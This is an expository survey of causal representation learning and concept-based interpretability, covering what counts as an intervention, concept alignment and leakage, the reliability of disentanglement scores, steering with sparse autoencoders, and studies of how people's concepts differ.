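Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The other model predicts a mean of 2.5 and a variance of ½. On Omar's first try, B still varies, so Sofia asks him to try again. On the second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia says that he has intervened on A as well. On the third, B is always 5 and A has the mean and variance she predicted, which she takes as proof that she was right.

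But Sofia accepted an action as the intended intervention only once the result matched her prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could dismiss the third result the same way, by saying that Omar must have disturbed A. The same excuse is possible in the metal ball example. If redness caused heat, painting balls red would make 82% of them hot. When only 50% are hot, a defender of that model can insist that the painter also cooled some of the balls.

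Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations in a model. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Sofia's interpretation copies the textbook definition. An action counts as setting B if it gives B the right distribution, leaves every other variable's dependence on its causes unchanged, and creates no dependence that the model's graph excludes. These conditions hold exactly when the action produces the predicted distribution, so every model that fits the observed data is valid under this interpretation, including models with their arrows reversed.

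One might hope that a more careful interpretation would avoid the circle. Jørgensen and colleagues list five properties that such an interpretation should have:

- An action that counts as setting a variable really does give it the intended distribution.
- If an action produces exactly what the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
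- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions people are considering.
- An action that creates a dependence excluded by the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

Each item on the list seems reasonable, but the last four together leave only the circular interpretation, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as painting a ball red, but the result differs from the model's prediction. Since the action counts as an intervention, its result must fit the model's graph. The result therefore exactly matches the model's prediction for some more complicated intervention, perhaps one that changes colour and temperature together, so the action must count as that intervention too. But then it counts as two interventions with different predictions, which is not allowed under the list. The action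 therefore cannot have counted as painting the ball red, so its result does not contradict the model's prediction for that intervention.

### Ways out of the circle

An experiment can refute a model only if we give up one of these properties. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

One option is to recognise only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes. An action may then match the model's prediction for a subtler intervention without counting as that intervention. Their example is a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In a simplified world, each unit of "bad" cholesterol raises a heart-disease score by 2, each unit of "good" cholesterol lowers it by 1, and total cholesterol is the sum of the two. A model fitted to observed data predicts that raising the total by 1 raises the score by 0.5. If somebody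 raises the total by adding one unit of bad cholesterol, the score rises by 2, which refutes the model. Sofia would have replied that this action also interfered with heart disease.

Another way is to count any action that sets a variable as an intervention on it, whatever else the action changes. Omar's second attempt then counts as an intervention setting B to 5, and it refutes Sofia's model even if A does cause B. This rule can reject good models if people can perform clumsy actions. It also leaves no valid model of total cholesterol and heart disease in the cholesterol example, whichever way the arrow points.

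A third way is to count only the simplest action that achieves the setting, which requires a measure of simplicity. Suppose somebody chooses among six places, three on the left and three on the right. The nearest left-hand place gives a penalty, and the other two on the left give a reward. A model predicts that going left brings a reward two times out of three. The model is right if the simplest way to "go left" is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps, because the person then always goes to the place with the penalty.

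Dropping the condition about new dependencies doesn't help much, since every model with an arrow between each pair of variables would still pass.

I don't think any of this shows that interventions are empty. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that working scientists avoid the circle by using protocols, background knowledge and conventions that restrict what counts as a given intervention. For example, if a study pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week and they also start exercising to offset the harm, most researchers would say the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. A rule about which actions count, fixed before anyone sees the result, makes a causal test informative. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that people share such a rule for learned representations, or that a human scientist and a language model share one when the model proposes the experiments and judges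 the results.

### What this means for learned representations

The problem remains even when an identifiability theorem applies. In one of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, A causes B, and a learner is trained on observational data and data from one clean intervention on each variable. This is enough for the theorem of Squires and colleagues, so the learner recovers the variables up to order and scale. It correctly learns that raising A by 1 raises B by 0.5. But a third action, which is absent from the training data, raises both A and B by 1. If that action counts as an intervention on A, as it does under the first two rules above, the model wrongly predicts that B will rise by 0.5. A guarantee about interventions therefore needs assumptions about all the actions people might take, as well as about the training data.

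Jørgensen and colleagues define a causal representation as one for which some causal model is valid, given a set of interventions and an interpretation. By this definition, a process has no single true causal representation, and learners should look for variables that support correct predictions instead of trying to recover the "real" ones. The definition alone allows even a representation that is always 0, so users have to add further requirements, for example that the variables keep most of the information in the input.

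Intervening on a network's activations has a clear meaning, such as setting activation 12 to 0.3. Simulators seem similar, since a program that renders balls has a size parameter and changing it is a well-defined act. This may be why tests of interventional disentanglement work so smoothly on rendered images. Interventions become ambiguous once the variable has a human name. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest. Developers could train it on human ratings or on a written set of principles, and people share no intuition about whether these are two ways of performing one intervention or two different interventions.

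### Forcing a concept in somebody's head

Concept alignment has a further difficulty. In the two-observer model, the person's concepts H are effects of the input X, and so are the machine's variables M. Forcing H therefore leaves M alone:

p(M | do(H := h)) = p(M).

Intervening on a concept is like hypnotizing someone to see every ball as red. The photographs and everything the machine computes from them stay the same.

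If we read the definition of alignment this way, it doesn't work. Changing the other concepts never affects a machine variable, so every representation passes the isolation condition, D1, even the mixed code (S, S XOR P). But changing the concept that a variable is meant to follow doesn't affect it either, so no variable passes the monotonicity condition, D2.

Marconato and colleagues clearly mean something else. They introduce the knobs as controls on the generative factors, which cause the input. Replacing those factors with the person's concepts changes what turning a knob means. Their preprint even refers to p(X | do(Hᵢ := hᵢ)), the effect on the input of intervening on a concept, but there is no such effect in the two-observer model.

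Their text supports several repairs. One is to use the ordinary conditional distribution p(M | H), which needs no intervention on H. They suggest this by saying that the map from H to M comes from averaging over the inputs, the factors and the confounders. But alignment then becomes a statistical property that confounding can distort. Suppose a person viewing the metal-ball photographs always sees the position correctly but misjudges the size in 10% of them, while the machine has a perfect size variable. Among the balls that the person calls large, the variable indicates "large" for 98% of those on the left but only 66% of those on the right, because a ball that looks large is more likely to be a misjudged small one on the right than on the left. The variable fails D1 because it seems to depend on position while the size concept is fixed, even though moving a ball would never change it. If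 an assistant had placed the balls at random, both figures would be 90%.

A second repair is to return to the generative factors and allow interventions only on those. This restores the usual meaning of an intervention, and the proof that D1 equals interventional disentanglement applies directly. But the definition then ignores differences between people. It would judge every variable the same way for a colour-blind viewer as for a viewer with full colour vision, which is the weakness of GlanceNets that the two-observer model was meant to remove.

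The third possibility is an imagined edit. In discussing what alignment requires, Marconato and colleagues describe a person who sees a picture of a dog and can work out how the machine's "dog" variable would change if they deleted the dog. Changing a concept then means changing the picture so that the person would describe it differently. This is probably closest to what most readers have in mind. It keeps the person's vocabulary and lets the change reach the machine through X.

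But many edited pictures contain no dog, so the editor has to decide what to put in its place and whether to remove its shadow and lead too. A machine variable may respond differently to each version, so the test needs a rule for choosing among them. Without one, a developer could easily repeat Sofia's mistake and discard an edited picture because a second variable moved, on the grounds that the edit must have changed a second concept. No variable can fail the test if pictures are discarded for that reason.

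A workable rule might be to count an edit as a change to one concept if the person, without seeing the machine's variables, reported that only that concept had changed. The machine could then fail the test, because its variables would play no part in choosing the edits. But the person would have to judge every test picture and could overlook some changes. If an edit also changed the lighting and the person did not notice, a variable's response to the lighting would be wrongly attributed to the edited concept. Some concepts may also be impossible to change alone. A car, for example, probably cannot be made less "sporty" without changing its shape, its colour or something else a viewer has a name for.

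### Three rungs of evidence

Joshi and colleagues approach the dispute from the other end in *Position*, by asking what each kind of evidence entitles a researcher to claim. They use Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Association concerns what goes with what in observed data. Intervention concerns the average effect of a change. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher rung. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

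| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read off this layer | The model computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or it also works on new attacks |
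| Counterfactual | On a prompt where an attack succeeded, which change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

The first row can mislead because an earlier layer might represent another property that affects both the activations and the refusal. In that case, the activations would predict refusal without contributing to it, much as gene B predicted a trait that it didn't cause.

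Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which may be too pessimistic for the narrowest claims. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. It is still difficult to decide which other parts of the computation to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when overwriting an activation gives the true counterfactual answer as an open research problem.

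The choice of intervention affects what a steering experiment can show. Suppose a developer adds a vector v to a model's activations and the model becomes more polite or refuses more often. This shows that v gives some control over the behaviour, but not that the model normally uses an internal variable for politeness, since v may combine several concepts or exploit a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the same vector works on different kinds of text, affects little else, and combines predictably with the rest of the computation. Overwriting an activation is a clearly defined act, but describing it as "increasing politeness" requires an interpretation of the kind that Jørgensen and colleagues study.

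### Concepts as what an interaction can reveal

Joshi and colleagues agree with Jørgensen and colleagues that researchers of language models cannot simply assume there is one true list of concepts. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for what an interpreter can discover through the interactions available to them. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a person with a magnet can tell them apart immediately.

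The same applies to sentiment and topic when they always change together, as in a collection where every film review is positive and every restaurant review is negative. One variable could stand for sentiment, topic or their combination, and it would have the same value on each review in all three cases. No method can separate the concepts using such a collection, no matter how many reviews it contains or how sparse the code is. Labels don't help either, because sentiment labels and topic labels divide the reviews the same way. A single negative film review would show which of the two the variable follows.

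On this view, the question "does the model have a variable for sentiment?" is incomplete until somebody specifies which changes are possible. The view also implies that a new way of interacting with a model may reveal structure that people would have to invent a word for.

### How often claims exceed the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how researchers describe their findings, using 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. They assigned each claim one rung for what the method can establish and one for what the wording suggests, then looked for claims whose wording was on the higher rung. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Typically, researchers changed activations and then claimed to have found "the circuit" for a behaviour, or showed that a classifier could read a property off a layer and then said that the model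 "encodes" it.

Most papers don't say which causal quantity they are estimating, so Joshi and colleagues inferred the rung from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Many researchers may use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can recover the information, and their figure would have been smaller if they had classed the word as a claim about association. They attribute the gaps to the field's young vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. They report that the main annotator was less confident about the larger gaps (4.0 on average for gaps of two rungs, against 4.9 where there was no gap), but agreement between annotators on confidence was close to chance. The study is decent evidence that the field's wording is ambiguous, but it doesn't estimate how many of the claims are false.

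### When nobody can intervene

Supporters of statistical definitions reply that, in practice, interventions on concepts are often unavailable. The balls in the photographs may no longer exist. No doctor will give a patient a bone spur to test a network, and nobody can rerun the events behind a newspaper archive. Joshi and colleagues concede that even inside a language model, where intervening is possible, it takes many experiments, and people have to label the outputs. They say that these demands helped make unsupervised methods like sparse autoencoders popular.

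Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test supports conclusions about other situations only if it rules out explanations under which the representation would pass the test but fail elsewhere. This is their answer to the pragmatic objection that a representation may need no causal account if it works on a well-chosen test task. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoders that lost accuracy when the data changed.

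The practical reply is a good reason to use statistical measures, but a weaker reason to define understanding by them. When causal researchers can't intervene, they also work from observed data, as Suter and colleagues do when they reweight photographs, but they have to state the assumptions that connect the data to the effects of a change. Total correlation can be measured without such assumptions, but nobody can predict from a value of zero what will happen when somebody moves the ball.

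## Measuring alignment and concept leakage

Total correlation has limits, but it is easy to compute. Causal definitions also need scores if developers are going to use them, and a score is useful only if it is low for representations that people could not understand. Many common scores fail this requirement, some badly.

### Testing isolation and monotonicity

Concept alignment requires isolation (D1) and monotonicity (D2). Marconato and colleagues measured both at once in GlanceNets, using a version of the DCI score with linear regressions as its predictors. If each variable has weight for only one concept and the regression is accurate, each variable is close to a linear function of that concept, so both conditions hold.

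Readers need the accuracy of the regression as well as its weights. The scrambled temperature variable, which stores levels 1 to 5 as 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, has weight only for temperature if the factors are independent. The weights alone would therefore give it a perfect score, although the regression explains only 9% of the variation in temperature. The GlanceNets study reports the accuracy separately.

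Linear DCI can also be too strict, because D2 allows curved relations, which a straight line fits poorly. The label penalty in GlanceNets favours a curved relation, but GlanceNets still scored higher than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons across three data sets and label shares from 1% to 100%.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues recommended measuring the two conditions separately, with the interventional robustness score for D1 and a rank correlation for D2. For many pairs of values g and g′ of a concept, with the other concepts fixed, the analyst calculates two distances,

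|g − g′|² and ‖E[M | do(g)] − E[M | do(g′)]‖²,

and checks whether larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the machine's variables. This is not quite a test of monotonicity, as three codes for five temperature levels show:

| Code for levels 1 to 5 | Monotonic? | Rank correlation of distances | Rank correlation of levels and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
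| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Yes | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | No | −0.56 | −0.3 |

The second code always rises with temperature, but it scores lower because its steps are uneven. Correlating the levels directly with the variable's averages, as in the last column, matches D2 better.

Neither approach covers concepts that affect one another. Marconato and colleagues said that no metric available in 2023 suited such concepts, or concepts that people have to interpret in blocks. For example, the rank correlation compares two temperatures with everything else fixed, but a metal ball changes colour when heated unless somebody repaints it. The usual way of calculating the robustness score from a fixed set of photographs assumes that no factor causes another, so it would treat half of the heated balls as red when 82% are.

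Linear DCI has a different problem, which is that if the temperature variable is noisy, the regression also uses the colour variable to predict the temperature. When the noise variance is half the temperature's variance, the colour variable gets roughly a third of the weight, even though each variable follows only its own concept. For blocks, there is no measure of whether a person can simulate the map.

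### High scores for mixed variables

Researchers who test identifiability theorems mostly use other scores. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two. R² is the share of the variation in the true factors that a regression on the learned variables can explain.

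To find out when these scores mislead, Joshi and colleagues built representations by formula instead of training them, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. They knew how each representation related to the factors, so they could attribute any wrong result to the scoring method. When the factors were strongly correlated, representations that mixed them had MCC scores as high as 0.97.

The reason is easy to see with two factors. Let size S and position P each be 1 or −1, and suppose a network stores 2S + P and S + 2P. Both variables respond to both factors, so neither deserves the name "size" or "position". The table compares the MCC with the robustness score, which was not among the scores in the study:

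| Correlation of size and position | MCC | Interventional robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 (the metal-ball photographs) | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

As the two factors become more alike, a mixture of them looks more like either one. The robustness score does not change, because moving a ball of fixed size shifts the first variable by the same amount however the photographer sampled the balls. (Not every mixture benefits from correlation. The 45-degree rotation stores a difference as well as a sum, and its MCC falls from 0.71 to 0.66 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.64.)

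By contrast, DCI disentanglement fell to nearly zero for almost any mixing. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because the variables still contain all the information but score about as low as noise. But a low score for a mixture seems about right if somebody has to understand the variables one at a time.

Three other situations caused trouble:

- **Missing factors.** The MCC averages only over the pairs it can match, so a representation that kept one factor out of ten and lost the rest scored 1. A missing factor may also be redundant. In an electrical circuit, the voltage is the current times the resistance, so leaving it out loses nothing, but none of the scores could recognise a factor that depends on two others.
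- **More variables than factors.** When the representation stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, the MCC was about 0.85, and it fell to about 0.65 with ten variables per factor, although the factors were fully recoverable. DCI disentanglement of a linear mixture rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of variables per factor grew from 1.5 to ten.
- **Few samples.** With half as many variables as samples, the MCC of pure noise reached 0.83.

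The last figure is alarming but probably comes from a very small sample. Joshi and colleagues show that the chance level of the MCC grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), for m variables and n samples. For 4,096 language model activations and 300 test sentences, the chance level would be around 0.24, which is still large enough to hide the difference between two methods. They advise reporting the score of a random representation next to the real one, which is easy to do.

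They recommend R² when factors are correlated, because it stayed reliable in that case. But a regression can undo mixing, so R² has the same value for S and P as for 2S + P and S + 2P. R² can therefore show that the information is present, which is what a linear identifiability theorem guarantees, but it can't test D1.

Because the representations were artificial, the study shows how far a score can be from the truth but not how often this happens with trained networks. The results for extra variables are probably the most relevant to language models, since sparse autoencoders have far more variables than any list of concepts.

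### Variables that respond to one concept and affect several

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 380,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, so that each sentence had a known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could also control how strongly two of these concepts were correlated, for example by adding positive sentences about science.

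The autoencoders' DCI scores looked good. Most variables were informative about only one concept, and simple classifiers could read all four concepts from the variables almost perfectly. The main weakness was that each concept was typically spread over about ten variables. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a variable might fail to affect its own concept, but would rarely affect the others.

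They then intervened on the variable most correlated with each value of a concept, such as "past tense", by setting it to five times its highest activation in training. They used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure how much this changed the log-odds of every concept value. The *selectivity* of a variable is the size of its effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other concepts.

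| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These are averages for weakly correlated concepts. Each sum covers about eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.25 means a typical unrelated value moved about half as much as the intended one. The best single variables did much better, with selectivities up to 1.29 in the full set of tests.

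When the researchers changed two variables at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore came from the individual variables rather than from interactions between them. Showing that two variables don't interact is no evidence that either one is selective.

Some of the damage may come from the method, which raises activations to five times their maximum, a level the model never normally reaches. Mueller and colleagues also cite evidence that the variables that detect a concept in the input often don't control it in the output. The high DCI scores may be partly due to the number of variables, given what Joshi and colleagues found.

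The result is not a counterexample to alignment, though, because D1 concerns what a variable responds to, while steering depends on what the rest of the network does with it. A variable could follow the tense of a sentence perfectly and still affect the topic of the model's output. A person would then interpret the variable correctly but be wrong to expect that changing it would change only the tense.

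### Concepts that carry extra information

Concept leakage occurs when a variable meant to represent one concept also contains information about another. Ordinary accuracy scores don't detect it. Suppose developers train a network to name the shape and size of an object, with a correct label for every picture, and then freeze it. Someone else trains a classifier on the network's outputs to tell whether the object is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size don't indicate position, so the classifier should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the "shape" and "size" variables also contain information about position.

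Marconato and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2022. In one, which repeated a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues, the networks learned concepts only from handwritten 4s and 5s, and a classifier then used those concepts to sort the other digits into odd and even. In the other, the networks learned the shape, size and rotation of simple figures that always appeared near the same spot. The test pictures showed figures in other places, and the label depended only on position. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect classifier.

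| Model | Digits | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | about 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without input rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | close to 0% |

A leakage of 80% corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, so the position was easy to predict from variables that were fully supervised to represent something else. A GlanceNet is trained for alignment in the same way with or without input rejection, but without it (the middle row) leakage was at least as high as in the bottleneck model. Marconato and colleagues concluded that alignment and disentanglement were not sufficient to prevent leakage.

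The low figures in the last row also need careful interpretation, because the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits as unfamiliar. The experimenters gave each rejected picture a random label, which has a 50% chance of being correct. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but it doesn't remove information about position from the variables.

### A definition and a theorem

A year later, Marconato and colleagues gave leakage a general definition. Let G′ be the factors that the concept variables M should not contain, and let Y be a label that depends only on G′. Somebody sets G′ by intervention, which cuts any link to the other factors through a confounder. Leakage is then the advantage of the best classifier that sees M over the best one that doesn't:

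Λ = max E[log q(Y | M)] − max E[log r(Y)].

(If the network adds noise to M, the first classifier averages its predictions over that noise.) The paper proves that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G′; Y).

Without M, the best prediction is each label's frequency, which gives an average log-likelihood of −H(Y). With M, a good enough classifier reaches at least −H(Y) + I(M; Y), and subtracting the first value from the second gives the lower bound. The upper bound holds because the input carries information about the label only through G′, so no classifier can extract more information about Y than G′ contains.

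Alignment then rules out leakage. If M is aligned with the intended concepts, its distribution depends only on those concepts and noise. The intervention has made G′ independent of them, so M is independent of G′ and therefore of Y. The best classifier can do no better than predicting the overall frequencies of Y, so Λ is zero. The same argument applies between two intended concepts. For example, a variable aligned with "fur" can't help tell cats from dogs if fur doesn't distinguish them.

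The theorem requires isolation on the pictures where leakage is measured, so it does not contradict the experiment, in which training for alignment did not help. According to the 2023 paper, the networks achieved isolation at most on pictures like the ones in training. The figures in those pictures hardly moved, so a variable could respond strongly to position and nothing in the training data would reveal it.

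### What zero leakage doesn't prove

The paper also claims a converse, that leakage can be zero only if M contains no information about G′. It derives this from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The paper uses it in the form I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G′). But Y is computed from G′, so M can't say more about Y than it says about G′, and the inequality runs the other way:

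I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G′).

A small example shows that the claim itself fails. Let G′ consist of two independent fair bits, where a records whether a figure is on the left and b records whether it is near the top. The label is Y = a, and the "size" variable leaks b. A classifier can read the figure's vertical position from M, but this doesn't help it tell left from right, so Λ is zero. Yet M contains a full bit of information it should not have, which a task about vertical position would reveal.

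Testing more labels helps, but even testing all of them would not be enough. Suppose a representation has the single variable S XOR P, where the size S is a fair bit and the position P is set independently of S. The variable is then independent of P, so leakage is zero for every label that depends on position. But moving a ball still flips the variable, so the representation fails the test for interventional disentanglement.

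Leakage above zero still proves that the separation has failed, since the theorem is sound. But a leakage test can't prove that the separation has succeeded.

### Leakage scores for bottleneck models

Two studies from 2025 measure leakage in concept bottleneck models by comparing the predicted concepts with the true ones. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a *concepts-task* score for each concept,

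CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

where Cᵢ is the true concept and Ĉᵢ the model's prediction of it. The score is positive when the prediction says more about the label than the concept itself does. Their *interconcept* score does the same for pairs of concepts, and is positive when two predictions share more information than the two true concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single measure of leakage, I(Y; Ĉ | C), which is the information that the predicted concepts Ĉ together add about the label Y when all the true concepts C are already known.

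The two approaches can disagree completely. Suppose the label is 1 if either of two concepts is present, all four combinations are equally common, and the model predicts the second concept exactly but the first one like this:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Prediction for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is always right. But the prediction also determines the label, so its concepts-task score is 0.62, and its interconcept score with concept 2 is 0.41. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero because the two true concepts already determine the label.

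For a user who corrects concepts, the first answer is more helpful. If the final layer has learned to output "1" whenever this prediction exceeds 0.25, an expert who replaces 0.4 with the correct value 0 makes the model give the wrong label. Makonnen and colleagues' conditional measure, however, can detect added information that the score of Parisini and colleagues misses. That score compares two amounts of information, so it would be zero for a prediction that loses some legitimate information and gains as much from elsewhere. The conditional measure would still register the gain.

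Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with how much leakage harms corrections. To measure this harm, they replaced every predicted concept with its true value and calculated how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a final layer trained on true concepts. Prediction accuracy alone can miss this harm. On rendered 3D shapes, two models predicted all the concepts and labels correctly, but after the replacement, one lost no accuracy and the other lost 67 percentage points.

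Across eight data sets, the correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score, from 0.41 to 0.86 for the interconcept score, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. The concepts-task score correlated more strongly with the loss than the older measure did on every data set, but the interconcept score did so on only five. The older measure also indicated substantial leakage in models built to have none. This is good evidence for the concepts-task score, though its correlation was weakest on one of the two real data sets, photographs of skin lesions.

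Makonnen and colleagues tested their leakage measure mostly on synthetic data. They generated data with 30 known levels of leakage and estimated the measure by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts. The estimates generally fell as the real leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier. Some were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, and the researchers attribute this to small samples and noise.

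### Why concepts leak

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces concept leakage to the training objective, which rewards a variable for predicting its concept but never penalises it for encoding other information. In the extreme case, a "bone spur" variable could encode the entire X-ray and still meet the objective perfectly.

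Their remedy adds a penalty on I(Mⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information a variable contains about the input beyond its concept. In practice, this pulls the variable towards a fixed value for each value of the concept, such as 3 when a bone spur is present and −3 when it is absent. For a continuous concept, the target is a multiple of the concept's value, so the penalty encourages monotonicity as well as isolation. It also makes clear which value to set when correcting a concept. In an ordinary bottleneck model, no particular number means "present", and developers who overwrite a concept typically use the 95th percentile of the variable's values.

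Another explanation, which Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2022, is that binary concepts leak because networks represent them with continuous numbers, which can hold additional information. The prediction of 0.4 in the table above is an example. Marconato and colleagues reply that the cause is a lack of separation, since a variable aligned with "tail" would contain only information about the tail, however precise its value. Both can be right, because continuous numbers make leakage possible, and separation fails when the network uses them to encode other information.

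Sources disagree on whether rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 eliminates leakage, and so on whether continuous codes are its only cause. Parisini and colleagues say that such "hard" models have no leakage by definition if developers train the final layer separately on true concepts, and their leakage scores for these models were close to zero. Makonnen and colleagues, citing the 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues, report that hard concepts still leak, though less.

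The disagreement is partly about words. A final layer trained only on true concepts can't have learned to exploit extra information in the predicted concepts, but the predictions may still contain it. Rounding them keeps this leakage small but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a network labels every metal ball on the left correctly but calls a fifth of the large balls on the right "small", so its errors depend on position. If each of the four kinds of ball is equally common, the binary prediction contains 0.007 bits of information about position, or 0.05 bits for someone who also knows the true size.

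A third group of causes rewards the network for using spare capacity in its concept variables to store extra information. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training rewards the model for encoding information about spread in "tumour grade". A final layer that is too simple has a similar effect. For instance, a linear layer can't compute the XOR of two concepts, but it can use the result if one of the concept variables already encodes it. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it, and too much weight made the models worse at the task.

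These incentives explain leakage in models that learn concepts and task together. They can't explain the leakage when the figures stood near one spot, because that concept network was frozen before anybody trained a classifier for position. Its training neither rewarded storing the position nor penalized it. Almudévar and colleagues' penalty would probably not have helped, since it acts only on variation in the training pictures. Developers who want "size" to stay the same when an object moves have to include pictures of objects in different places.

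## Whose concepts count, and what studies with people show

Most scores for alignment and leakage compare a machine's variables with labels, which stand in for somebody's concepts. This substitution relies on four assumptions about the person who has to understand the machine:

- They have a stable set of concepts.
- Researchers can find out what those concepts are.
- Labels capture them.
- The person can follow a simple map between their concepts and the machine's variables.

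### How much people's concepts differ

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested how 1,799 people understood ordinary words. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person got one word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions twice, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Their two answers matched 88% of the time. A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers, allowing for that much inconsistency. It found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

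In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the results showed a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

People seem to have stable concepts, at least within one session, but they don't all have the same ones. This supports Marconato and colleagues' decision to tie the vocabulary H to a particular person. Concept labels may still be useful, because similarity judgments cover more than what a word refers to. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still agree on which birds are finches.

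The paper reports that two random people agreed on only 50% of judgments on average, and on as few as 33% for some words. These percentages are hard to interpret because, when a question has two possible answers, random pairs from a large group agree at least about half the time, however the group splits. They presumably measure something stricter than simple agreement. The grouping doesn't depend on them.

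There is less evidence about stability over longer periods. *Individual differences in naturally occurring affect predict conceptual breadth* found that people who reported a more positive mood had broader concepts if their arousal was low and narrower concepts if it was high. The study compared different people, not the same person in different moods, so it only hints that someone's concepts might shift from day to day.

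Marti and colleagues also found that people don't notice these differences. Participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody shared. This makes the case of the doctor and the patient harder, because a patient who thinks "chronic" means severe, when the doctor means lasting, has no reason to ask about it, as they might with an unfamiliar word like "intraepithelial". Marconato and colleagues warn that labels from a public collection can also be familiar names with meanings the user doesn't share.

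### Getting from concepts to labels

People can have a concept without having a word for it. *FaCT* (2025) asked participants to rate whether each of 46 collections of images showed a single understandable concept. The instructions told them that a concept may be visually clear even if it is hard to name. If H contains only properties a person can name, it leaves out some of what they understand.

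A label can also seem right but be wrong. The same instructions include a set of images whose highlighted areas are all black. "Black" is still the wrong label, because the highlighting covers only part of each black region.

Odd-one-out tests have a similar weakness. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 participants answered 18 questions each, some of which asked which of five images did not belong. In the sample question, the right answer was the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant could choose it for either reason, so a correct answer doesn't show which concept they had in mind. Participants also had to name concepts in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

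Describing a concept without hints is probably a more realistic test than judging how well an image fits a given word. *VITAL* (2025) studied generated images that are meant to show what a neuron responds to. Its 58 participants judged how well an image fitted a given word, then how well it fitted real pictures that activated the neuron, and finally described an image in their own words. The first task is too easy because the word tells people what to look for. The paper reports an advantage of more than 0.2 in median similarity score for its own method.

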